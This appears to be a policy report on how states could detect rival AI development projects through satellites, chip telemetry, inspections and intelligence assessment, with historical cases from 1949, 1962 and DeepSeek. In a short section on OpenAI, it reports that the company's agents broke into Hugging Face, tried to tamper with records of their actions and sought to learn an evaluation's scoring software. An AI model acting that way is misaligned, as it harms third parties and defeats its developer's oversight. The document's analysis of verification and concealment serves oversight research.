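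### What a finished building hides

Most sources that can give early notice detect a project's computing capacity but reveal little about how the owner uses it. The same chips can switch from running a chatbot to training its successor from one day to the next. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that optical imagery can't show what a data center's chips are doing, and Epoch AI says that it sometimes doesn't know which company uses a site, or how much of it.

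Power use is not much help either. Large sites use on average 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. If a site's load rises from 65% to 75%, the site may have started a training run or gained customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that inspectors would struggle to classify a state's computing from measurements such as power, because the state could disguise what it was running. A foreign observer would have worse measurements than an inspector. Data reported by the chips might show more.

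Idle chips delay the signal further. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) counts 62 data center projects at Horinger and cites an estimate by Tencent that China's AI chips were in use less than 30% of the time on average. If that is right, China could more than triple the computing it does without adding a building. Satellites would have shown the data centers for years but would not detect the increased use, except perhaps as extra heat.

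In the invented project that began with a chip order, building started in month 4, the large run in month 16 and the recursion in month 21. If a satellite analyst spotted the site in month 5, the rival would have 11 months' notice of the run and 16 of the recursion. But every data center that looked similar would give the same warning. The roof, fans and power lines would change little when the recursion began, so there is no useful upper limit on the lag between its start and its detection by satellite.

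### How long a covert site could stay hidden

Published work on hidden data centers focuses on how large a site can be before someone finds it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what observers could detect at four sizes. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and usually stands out because it has large cooling equipment beside a fairly small building. A site with the equivalent of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. One with the equivalent of 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container, with no distinctive cooling visible from outside.

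Koopmanschap and Barten take their threshold of 10 MW from one open-source experiment, in which a program examined satellite images for data centers. It found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. The threshold assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. The experiment also tested how well the program recognizes a data center, whereas an intelligence service would have to search a whole country full of factories and warehouses. If the owner actively conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice, though hiding the largest would be difficult. The million or so chips with no known owner set a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

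A smaller site has to run for longer. The training run that took 145 days on 100,000 H100s would take about four years on 10,000. But the open project that adapted an existing model using 53,000 chip-hours would take about five hours on 10,000 chips, if the work could be spread across them efficiently. Several hidden sites could also share one large run. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of about 5,000 chips could train a model together, so they would rather track chips than search for buildings.

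Estimating how soon observers would discover a covert site requires an assumption about their chance of finding it each month. If that chance were 5% during construction, the site would have a 46% chance of still being secret after 15 months of building. With a 10% monthly chance of discovery, the figure would be 21%, and with 2% it would be 74%. Nobody has measured the monthly chance, which would depend on the size of the site, the country and how hard its rivals were looking.

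The chance of detection would probably fall once the building was finished, because the trucks and construction workers would be gone. A site that went undetected during construction might then stay hidden for much longer than one that had just broken ground. Combining sources helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. An underground site with its own generator is hidden from both ordinary satellite images and grid data. Seismic sensors might pick up its cooling machinery, but someone would first have to suspect the site and put sensors nearby.

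The lags below run from the event in the second column, and a negative lag means the signal comes before the event. The lags are rough judgments, and those for images assume that someone is already watching the area.

| Source | Event seen | Typical lag | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite images | Land clearing and construction | Days to a few weeks | Mistaking a data center for a warehouse, or the reverse |
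| Radar satellite images | New structures, even under cloud | 1–2 weeks | Too little detail to identify the building |
| Thermal images | Chips starting to run | Days to weeks, largely untested | Mistaking ordinary use for a dangerous run |
| Power and grid connections | A large new supply of electricity | Minus years to minus weeks, if records are accessible | Missing off-grid power |
| Chip sales | Large purchases | 1–4 months | Not knowing the buyer or the building |
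| Customs records | Chip imports | 1–2 months for published totals | Missing domestic and smuggled chips |
| Permits and company filings | The opening of a building | Minus years to minus months | Counting projects that stall, and missing secret ones |
| Hiring and publications | A new team, or a new silence | Months to more than a year | Reading ordinary business as a secret project |
| Released models | The end of training | Months, or never | Assuming that the best public model is the best model |
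| Human sources and cyber espionage | Potentially any step, including a recursion | Same day to never | Trusting a source who is wrong or under the rival's control |

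## How soon chip and data-center telemetry gives a signal

Satellites can show a rival that a data center exists, but not that its chips have switched from serving customers to a dangerous project. Equipment inside the building could reveal the switch through *telemetry*, which is data that chips or data centers report automatically about their location or use. A rival can get this data only if the owner agrees, the chip's maker builds in the reporting, or the rival steals it.

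In the imagined case of countries A and B, country B waited 50 days for its first signal. If a meter in the data center had raised an alarm on day 2, country B would have gained 48 days. In the 120-day version of the dash, it would then have finished a week early instead of 41 days late.

That assumes everything after the alarm still takes as long as it did before. The technical lag, from the event to the alarm, can be seconds or days. A procedural lag follows while the observer queries the alarm, hears the owner's explanation and perhaps sends inspectors. In the formula for the margin, the technical lag is the detection lag, and the procedural lag is part of the assessment lag.

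### Locating a chip

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 km a second, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond the round trip takes. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds can't be more than 400 km away. A round trip to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

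A slow reply is weaker evidence than a fast one, because a busy network or an indirect cable route can also cause delay. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is near its approved site than at finding a missing one. It also depends on the key staying secret. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chips will probably need better protection against tampering before states can rely on the method.

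The measurement takes less than a second. If the server checks once a day, it will detect a change about half a day late on average. But a government that starts a dash in an existing data center doesn't have to move any chips, so the check would not detect the dash.

Nvidia already has software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. TechInformed, relaying Reuters, describes an early version that used response times to estimate which country a chip was in. Nvidia first offered the software as an option, then made it compulsory on November 30, 2026 for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-center chips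 and that Nvidia will also make physical checks, but has announced no penalties for customers who refuse. The software therefore covers perhaps one in 200 of the world's frontier AI chips.

The requirement is meant to catch smugglers. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* says the tool verifies chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. If officials look at the results only during audits, how soon they see a problem depends on how often audits happen, however fast the software is. The arrangement also gives China no information about American data centers and Washington none about Huawei's chips.

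Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exporters of advanced chips to use some method of detecting illegal diversion. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, in a version that doesn't force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

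By November the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Lawmakers were still circulating revised wording at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the bill became law this December, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. It would cover chips that companies export or transfer from then on, so it might not cover chips already installed abroad.

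### Finding out what the chips are doing

Usage reports come closer to what country B needs to know. A small program on each server measures how busy the chips are and sends the figures to the observer. Fleet Intelligence already collects such readings for Nvidia's last three chip generations, including power draw and the state of the links between chips, according to Converge Digest. The readings are sent continuously, but they go to the chips' owner through a service that Nvidia manages, and no rival government receives them.

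An observer who did receive them could add up the chip-hours and compare the total with the work the owner has declared. If a site has 100,000 chips and the owner can account for 90% of their time, the remaining 10,000 chips would need about four years to finish the run that takes the whole site 145 days. If the owner can account for only half the time, the run would take 290 days. This method can't identify the undeclared work, but it puts an upper limit on its size.

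The reports have to be frequent. A weekly report would flag the 145-day run when it was at most 5% complete, but the 14.5-day run on a million chips could be almost half complete by then.

Power meters inside the building can add detail. Chips that train one model together pause at the same moments to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in step. Power use is usually more irregular when chips are serving customers. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests that observers could tell the two apart more reliably if the owner temporarily let them see some of the code, because they could then record the power use of known work.

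Public electricity figures will remain much cruder. President Trump signed a permitting law on December 3, 2026 (AP, *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*). Mint's *What’s in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump’s Desk* reports that it requires data centers to report their energy use to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. That fills part of a gap in American statistics, but a building's total hides the second-by-second pattern, and monthly figures would arrive too late for a 14.5-day run.

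Meters can also track the traffic between chips, which is harder to disguise. In ordinary training of a model with a trillion weights, each full exchange of updates between groups of chips moves about two terabytes, whereas a group that answers customers' questions only has to send out text. *Mechanisms to Verify* therefore suggests dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the code.

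*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that, with a year's preparation, governments could securely limit traffic to about 100 kilobytes a second. At that rate, sending two terabytes would take 231 days. A meter would detect traffic over the limit within seconds. But researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so a limit that prevents a large run today may not prevent one in two years.

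### Re-running a sample

Usage reports rely on the owner to describe the work accurately, and observers could check the description by repeating some of the work. The owner records each job's program, inputs and outputs in a form it can't change later. The observer picks jobs at random, and a computer that both sides trust runs them again. If the results don't match, either the record is wrong or there was a technical fault.

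If a share f of the recorded jobs is false, the chance that n random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of jobs are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. An observer making ten checks a day would need 30 days to do that many. If half the jobs are false, the first day's ten checks give a 99.9% chance. Sampling therefore works well for detecting a dash that takes over much of a site but poorly for finding a small project there.

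The same program can give slightly different results on different runs, so observers have to decide how large a mismatch to count. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates this method as probably achievable within a year but says it is unclear whether the method could leave less than 1% of a site's traffic unexplained. A later note in the same document is more optimistic and predicts prototypes within months. The computer that both sides trust may be harder to provide. *Mechanisms to Verify* calls shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order," and this computer would handle some of the owner's most valuable secrets.

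### Sending people

Inspectors can count the chips, compare the count with the owner's declaration and leave cameras behind to show whether any chips are removed. This needs no new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify* says it could begin immediately if the owner let the inspectors in.

The lag depends on how often inspectors visit. If they come every 90 days, the next visit comes an average of 45 days after a change, and an owner who knows the dates can prepare. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes this objection to the Chip Security Act, which allows "periodic" audits without requiring surprise. But if the same number of visits came entirely at random, the average wait would be 90 days, because some gaps between visits would be very long. More frequent visits, or cameras that transmit continuously, would shorten the wait.

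Inspectors can also talk to the staff, who may know about a recursion that no meter would identify. According to *Mechanisms to Verify*, interviews and whistleblower protection should work well for many kinds of claim. But investigators can be slow to act on even a good tip. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward people who report smuggling and, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, require the government to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. That deadline may be reasonable for smuggling, but it is about four times as long as the 14.5-day run.

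### When the data stop

Any of these systems can stop reporting, and a state about to break an agreement might well switch them off. So the observer has to treat missing data as a signal. An observer who expects a reading every minute will notice within a few minutes that none has come.

Silence from chips that stop reporting is also highly ambiguous. At the failure rate assumed for training runs, a site with 100,000 chips loses about 55 a day, and a software update or a cut cable could silence thousands at once. Suppose that each year innocent faults silence 100 large sites for more than a day, and that a dash silences one site for that long every ten years. Then only about one long silence in 1,000 comes from a dash, and a government that raised an alarm every time would soon start ignoring the alarms. These rates are invented, but dashes would have to be very common, or faults very rare,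 for silence alone to be good evidence.

If every site in a country stops sending data in the same hour, or the owner of one site refuses both repairs and visitors, an accident is much less likely to be the cause. The purpose of a deliberate shutdown would still be unclear, because a government might cut off the data to protest sanctions or because it has caught an inspector spying. An agreement could reduce the ambiguity by giving the owner, for instance, 24 hours to restore the data or admit inspectors. Refusing to do either would then be a violation, whatever the chips were doing.

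### From the alarm to an answer

In a hypothetical case, an alarm sounds on the first day of a large undeclared run. The observer's analysts take three days to rule out a faulty sensor, and the owner then takes ten days to send an inadequate explanation. The two governments argue about access for 14 days. Inspectors then take three days to travel and examine the site, and they report on day 31. The 145-day run still has 114 days left by then, but the 14.5-day run ended more than two weeks earlier and its weights could have been moved anywhere.

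A faster sensor would hardly change this, because procedure takes 30 of the 31 days. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." He wants checks that work during training and a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity. If the owner had two days to explain itself and three to admit inspectors, and the other steps took as long as before, the inspectors would report on day 12, leaving two and a half days to decide and respond before the shorter run finished.

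### What is ready

*Mechanisms to Verify* reviewed most of these methods in November 2024, when they existed only as proposals, and predicted that the great majority would need years of research. The ratings below are rough judgments of the methods' state at the end of 2026. Each lag is the time from the event to the alarm, and the procedure can add days or months to it.

| Method | What it can establish | Technical lag | Readiness |
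|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A chip is near its approved site | Seconds to a day | Software in use on over 100,000 chips; strong tamper protection needs new hardware |
| Usage reports | How busy the declared chips are | Minutes to a week | Software in use, but no rival government receives the data |
| Power meters | The site's work has changed | Minutes to days | Meters exist; telling training from other work is unproven |
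| Traffic limits | Separate groups of chips aren't training one model by today's methods | Seconds | About a year to install securely |
| Re-running a sample | The declared work is genuine | Hours to weeks | Prototypes; a trusted computer could take years |
| Inspection | The number of chips, and what the staff will tell | Weeks to months | Possible at once, with consent |

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly judge that states couldn't verify rules about data-center computing today by combining these methods, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small sites and intelligence agencies use the same chips for secret work. An easier case might take less time. Still, five years is longer than most of the forecasts for automated AI research allow.

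### Assurance and secrets

A government that lets a rival measure its chips reveals more than whether it is keeping an agreement. Daley points out that usage data could reveal how fast a state can mobilize its computing, where its bottlenecks are and how often a company runs experiments. The rival can store the data and learn more from it later with better AI. Under MAIM, the rival can also use a list of the country's data centers to choose targets.

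Daley compares this with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union, which feared spying, offered three. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspections. He thinks a similar conflict over AI could escalate, with a state afraid of spying restricting the data, its rival demanding more access because of the remaining uncertainty, and that demand making the first state more afraid.

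China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain back doors that would give the United States access, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia says its chips have no back doors, kill switches or tracking hardware. Beijing has little reason to believe an American company's denial, and Washington would be no more trusting of a Chinese chip.

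Engineers have tried to answer the objection with equipment that reveals only whether the owner has complied. In one design, a secure processor beside each AI chip takes snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declared work. The rival sees only the verdict. An enclosure destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues propose simple verification hardware in each data center and a separate data center, examined by both sides, where they can check sensitive work without seeing it.

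These designs probably do most to weaken the objection about commercial secrets, since a yes-or-no answer about a training run reveals little about how a company trains its models. They do less to conceal targets, because a location check can report only a chip's general area, but inspectors have to know the address. The designs also have to withstand attempts by a state's best engineers to defeat them, and Daley regards it as conjecture that any design would. The scientists who developed monitoring for the later nuclear test ban spent two decades on joint testing.

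A state must also want the arrangement. Daley thinks rivals might exchange warnings if neither expects a short lead to last. If a lead could become permanent, the leader would give up its advantage by agreeing, so other states may find telemetry hardest to get when they most need it.

### Projects that the meters miss

Telemetry covers only chips that have been declared or fitted with the equipment. It would miss the million or so frontier chips with no known owner, and a state that makes its own chips could leave some out of its declaration. Finding those chips requires satellites, trade records and spies. Telemetry still helps indirectly, because a state that can't misuse its declared chips has fewer to run its project on, so the project takes longer.

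Research that needs little computing is harder to monitor. A developer might find a better training method through small experiments that look like everyday work, then use it to train a dangerous model in a run below the agreed limit. Daley notes that models can also gain abilities by reasoning for longer when they answer, without a new training run. A limit set in FLOP would have to fall as methods improve, and observers would need to know how much the methods had improved.

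An intelligence recursion might show up in telemetry clearly or hardly at all. If its owner took most of a site's chips away from customers, usage reports and sampling could reveal the change within days. But a company whose AI systems already do much of its research could gradually hand over the rest to them, using chips it had truthfully declared as research chips. Every reading would be accurate, but the rival might learn of the recursion only if inspectors asked the researchers who was now choosing the experiments.

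## From a signal to a judgement

A researcher who gives the inspectors an evasive answer may be hiding a recursion or protecting a trade secret. Analysts must decide which is more likely, and how sure they are, before leaders can treat the answer as a warning. In the imagined case, this assessment lag took up 60 of the 111 days that country B needed after the first signal, more than the decision and the response combined.

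### How much one indicator proves

Suppose country B's intelligence service has a list of 1,000 suspicious sites, and 20 of them, or 2%, hide a dash. The service looks for an indicator, such as a sudden cut in the computing a company sells to customers. The indicator appears at 80% of the sites that hide a dash and 5% of the innocent ones, so the service will find it at 16 of the 20 and 49 of the 980. Only 16 of these 65 sites hide a dash, so the probability that any one of them does is about 25%.

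The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the indicator = odds before × (share of dashes that show it ÷ share of innocent cases that show it)

The odds start at 1 to 49, and the indicator multiplies them by 16, because 80% is 16 times 5%. A second, independent indicator of the same quality multiplies them by 16 again. They are then 256 to 49, which is a probability of about 84%. A third would raise it to about 99%.

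Intelligence Community Directive 203 gives American analysts standard words for probabilities. They would call a dash "unlikely" at 25% and "very likely" at 84%. The first indicator makes a dash 12 times as probable as before, but analysts would still have to tell their leaders that it is unlikely.

If each indicator takes a month to collect, getting from 25% to 84% takes a month. Country B had 19 days to spare in the 180-day dash, so 30 more days of checking would have made its sabotage 11 days late. It could avoid this delay by collecting both indicators at once, but it would have to look for the second at all 1,000 sites instead of the 65 that showed the first.

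Waiting the extra month can also mislead the analysts. If the second indicator fails to appear, the probability drops from 25% to about 6%, and they will probably move on to another site. But one dash in five doesn't show the second indicator. A service that requires both indicators will miss 36% of all dashes, however long it waits.

Leaders could avoid the delay by acting on one indicator, but they would then be wrong about three sites in four. That error rate might be acceptable if acting means asking an awkward question in private, but it would hardly be acceptable if acting means wrecking a data center.

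All these percentages are invented, and some would be hard to replace with real ones. Analysts could measure the 5% by watching ordinary data centers, but they have no known dashes from which to measure the 80%. The 2% is a judgment about what the rival is trying to do, and the result depends heavily on it. Two indicators raise the probability of a dash to 97% if 10% of the suspicious sites hide one, but to only 20% if 0.1% do.

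Even specialists find it hard to set the starting figure for China. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines Beijing's aims in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He considers four readings of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a "messy" mixture of them. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it isn't the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Two analysts could agree with all of this and still choose starting figures as far apart as 0.1% and 2%.

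### When the indicators share a cause

The jump to 84% assumes that the two indicators are independent, meaning that innocent sites with the first are no more likely than other innocent sites to have the second. Often they are more likely. A data center that gains customers uses more electricity and gives off more heat, so an analyst who sees both indicators learns little more than from seeing just one.

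The table keeps everything else the same, including the 80% chance that a dash with the first indicator also shows the second.

| Chance that an innocent site with the first indicator also shows the second | Probability of a dash after both |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 84% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 80% | 25% |

In the last row, the second month of work achieves nothing. In the row above it, the second indicator multiplies the odds by only 1.6. If later indicators overlapped just as much, the analysts would need six more after the first to reach 84%, which would take six months instead of one.

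AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when Beijing is preparing a national cloud computing service. The same service would explain new buildings, new power lines and a burst of hiring. An analyst who treated the four observations as independent would put the probability of a dash above 99.9%. If the cloud project caused all four, the correct probability would still be about 25%.

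Human sources can overlap in the same way. Three informants may agree because all of them heard the story from one engineer. AI Frontiers also raises the possibility that a government wants to look less advanced than it is. Such a government can suppress several indicators together. It might keep the chatbot running, publish dull papers and give its own diplomats a false account. Two missing indicators would then be little more reassuring than one.

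The best second indicator is one that would go wrong for a different reason from the first. After an odd power reading, talking to an employee is worth more than taking another power reading, though it usually takes longer.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

American analysts once had to judge a secret foreign project in this way, and they did so quickly. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on August 29, 1949. Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive, reconstructs what happened next from declassified documents.

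On September 3 an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters for catching radioactive dust. One filter gave 85 counts a minute on a Geiger counter, 35 above the threshold for an alert, according to Northrup and Rock's account in the CIA's internal journal. It was the detection system's 112th alert. The previous 111 all had natural causes, such as earthquakes, so someone judging only by that record would have put the chance of a bomb at about 1%.

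The Air Force sent up more planes, and its contractor Tracerlab analyzed the dust. The Los Alamos laboratory analyzed a sample separately. The Navy had been collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington since April and also found fission products. Britain had no routine sampling flight planned until September 14, but it sent special flights after the Americans warned it that the radioactive air was coming. These checks ran in parallel, and any errors would have had different causes, since a faulty filter on one plane would not have contaminated rainwater in Washington.

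President Truman heard about the signal before the analysts had finished studying it. On September 9 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave him what Burr calls a "carefully worded report" of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific. The cause was uncertain, but Hillenkoetter's first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia. On September 19 the Air Force's technical director wrote up the finding, and by the next day a panel of scientists that included Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush had endorsed it. On September 23 Truman announced that the United States had evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks" (Truman 1949, *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*).

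The detection lag was therefore five days and the assessment lag 17. The announcement came three days after that, 25 days after the explosion.

The sampling network had been operating routinely only since the spring, so a test a year earlier might have gone unnoticed. Two acoustic stations also recorded the blast, but the signals were so weak that nobody recognized them until a later review, when analysts knew what to look for.

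Other government analysts were still getting it wrong. On September 20, the day the panel's endorsement was ready, the CIA's estimates office repeated that the Soviets would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. According to Burr, the office had little contact with the scientific side of intelligence and had failed to consider secret reports that a plant in the Soviet zone of Germany was making distilled calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. In 1948 Hillenkoetter had told Truman that a test by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible", but after the test he told Congress that the estimate was off by just "a few months".

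Seventeen days is probably an optimistic guide for AI. Fresh fission products have almost no innocent explanation, so a good sample can be convincing even when the starting probability is 1%. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on military planning for AGI, points out that nuclear weapons leave radiological signatures, whereas AGI needs computing, electricity and expertise, which are found in dozens of places. The filters also detected a bomb that already worked. For warning time, the equivalent would be a judgement that the Soviets were a few months from a test, and the CIA's estimate of when they would test was off by almost four years.

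### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, according to FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025). The signals before the release were public. DeepSeek had described its V2 model in a paper in May 2024 and its V3 model in another that December.

The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* mentions reports that Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the fall of 2024. Yet senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said that R1 had surprised them. The Cipher Brief cautions that much of what the intelligence agencies knew is classified, so they may have understood DeepSeek well but failed to inform senior officials. In that case, leaders would have been no better prepared to make decisions than if the agencies had known nothing.

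Investors were slow too, although they had money at stake and were not bound by secrecy rules. Mok records in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on January 27, a week after the release.

The officials mainly lacked a reason to take the signals seriously. A paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) calls DeepSeek a strategic shock because it overturned the assumption that China couldn't produce globally competitive AI at scale. That assumption corresponds to the starting probability in the arithmetic above. An analyst who starts at 0.1% instead of 2% needs a third independent indicator to reach about 80%, and so loses another month, even if he reads every paper on the day it appears.

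Some of the evidence for a better starting figure was in the papers' author lists. Another Hoover Institution study examined the researchers behind DeepSeek's five openly available papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. An observer who thought China depended on American universities for its AI talent could have begun to doubt it before R1 came out.

Officials in Washington were also relying on the companies for their sense of the race. The Washington Times (2025) reported that, according to Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI, the company had told officials from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy that it believed it was four to six months ahead. That estimate may have been better than it looked in January, since OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, a little over four months before R1. But OpenAI presumably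 had better models in-house than it had released, and nobody outside DeepSeek knew what DeepSeek had. Officials who had heard OpenAI's estimate could reasonably have expected more notice than they got.

The assessment took at least two months, counting from R1's public preview in November. DeepSeek was not hiding or making a dash, and officials had no deadline forcing them to hurry.

### OpenAI and its own agents

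A developer can be slow to understand events on its own computers. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 on the Hugging Face break-in dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not establish that its own agents had probably been responsible until July 20, nine days after the attack began.

Working out the purpose of the attack took longer. On August 26, another 37 days later, the evaluators at METR published their own investigation. They concluded that the agents' main aim had apparently been to learn how the evaluation's scoring software worked, not to steal the answers.

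This incident happened inside a developer, not in a rival state's project, so its timing can't be used as the assessment lag for a dash. The agents had tried to tamper with records of their actions, but no government was trying to deceive OpenAI, which could also read its own logs and question its own engineers. A foreign intelligence service without these advantages would be doing well to establish who was responsible within nine days. For a suspected recursion, the second question, about purpose, is harder to answer than the first. American intelligence had the same difficulty in 2007 with a building in Syria, when it was much more confident that the building was a reactor than that it belonged to a weapons program.

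### Who would make the judgment

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, does the public work. It evaluates both American AI systems and those of adversaries. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, including R1, which had been released more than eight months earlier. Some of that delay was organizational, since the department had given CAISI its present name and mission only in June. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models, most of which are made outside Britain, and developers give it access to some of them before release.

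Both bodies are good at finding out what a model can do once they have it, but a state making a dash would not hand its model over. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec says that China runs models that aren't public, so the real gap between the two countries may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

A judgment about a secret project would therefore have to come from the intelligence agencies, perhaps with CAISI or its British counterpart explaining what a stolen test result meant. Stokes has also written that for decades American intelligence hasn't been organized to gather technological secrets. If he is right, the people who recruit a source and the people who can understand what he tells them may never have worked together, as was the case in 1949.

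Stokes wants the government to build a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds that frontier systems reach. The inputs are largely chips, electricity and people. Performance is closer to what leaders need to know, but an outsider can rarely test a rival's best system. Stokes also asks whether the owner can turn AGI into national power, because a system has to do specific valuable tasks at a reasonable cost before it changes the balance between states. An intelligence service could therefore be right about inputs and performance and still misjudge the danger.

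He also wants the agencies to decide beforehand how much evidence would be enough. In remarks relayed by Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, among others, should study what intelligence they would need to justify measures ranging from espionage to missile strikes. This could shorten the assessment lag without new sensors. For example, if analysts knew that the president wanted 80% confidence before considering sabotage, and knew which two indicators would get them there, they could start collecting both on the first day. Stokes concedes that AGI may not emerge at a distinct moment or in a way that others can observe, in which case no list of indicators would be conclusive.

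He recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might step in. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes one that a think tank has run six times, with participants advising an imaginary president. The exercise opens with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. The players therefore know the rival's decision, budget and deadline from the start, while real analysts might need most of those 12 months to establish them. In a harder version, the players would get one indicator and a probability of 25%, and would have to decide whether to wait a month for the next indicator.

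## From a judgement to a decision: what past crises show

Players in an exercise have to decide before the session ends, but real leaders can put a decision off for years. In the imagined case, country B's decision lag was 21 days. For some real crises, governments have released enough minutes, cables and memos for historians to date each step.

Leaders decided how to respond within hours or days when the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and when Egypt and Syria were about to attack Israel in 1973. They took months or years to decide what to do about suspected nuclear weapons programs in China, Iraq and Syria. Washington had months of warning that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, but many of its allies didn't believe the warning.

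### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping large amounts of military equipment to Cuba. On August 22 and 23 John McCone, the CIA's director, told President Kennedy that Moscow might be sending missiles that could hit the United States. McCone had no direct evidence, and the government's leading Soviet experts thought Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would never take such a risk. Holland (2005), in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, explains why the government didn't find out who was right until mid-October.

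The best way to check was to fly a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, across Cuba. On August 29 a U-2 photographed new anti-aircraft missiles there, of the type that had shot down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. The next day another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and on September 9 a third was lost over China. On September 10 Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who feared an international uproar if Cuba shot one down, persuaded his colleagues to replace the next long flight with four short ones. Two would stay over international waters, and the other two would cross only small parts of central and eastern Cuba. The CIA also canceled flights when forecasters expected more than 25% cloud, so the four flights took until October 7.

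Missile equipment reached the area around San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, on September 17 and 18. None of the four flights covered that area. A Cuban agent had reported very secret work there, and two refugees described large missiles heading west from Havana. On October 4 McCone protested that nobody had photographed western Cuba for more than a month, and the State Department won a few more days for a study of alternatives to the U-2. On October 9 officials approved a single flight over the west, after hearing that a U-2 had a one-in-six chance of being shot down over Cuba. The plane flew on October 14 and took 928 photographs in six minutes. The film reached the photo interpreters just before 10 the next morning, according to NGA's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, and by 4 p.m. they had found the missiles.

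Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on October 16, 1962. He took about five days to decide on a naval blockade, settling on it by October 21. He announced it the next day, and the navy began enforcing it on October 24.

The earlier decision about whether to look had taken far longer. Thirty-four days passed between the meeting that restricted the flights and the flight that found the missiles. Most of that time would count as detection lag in the formula for the margin, although the cause was political. A government that suspected an intelligence recursion could face a similar choice if the only way to confirm it was to break into a foreign company's network and risk a scandal.

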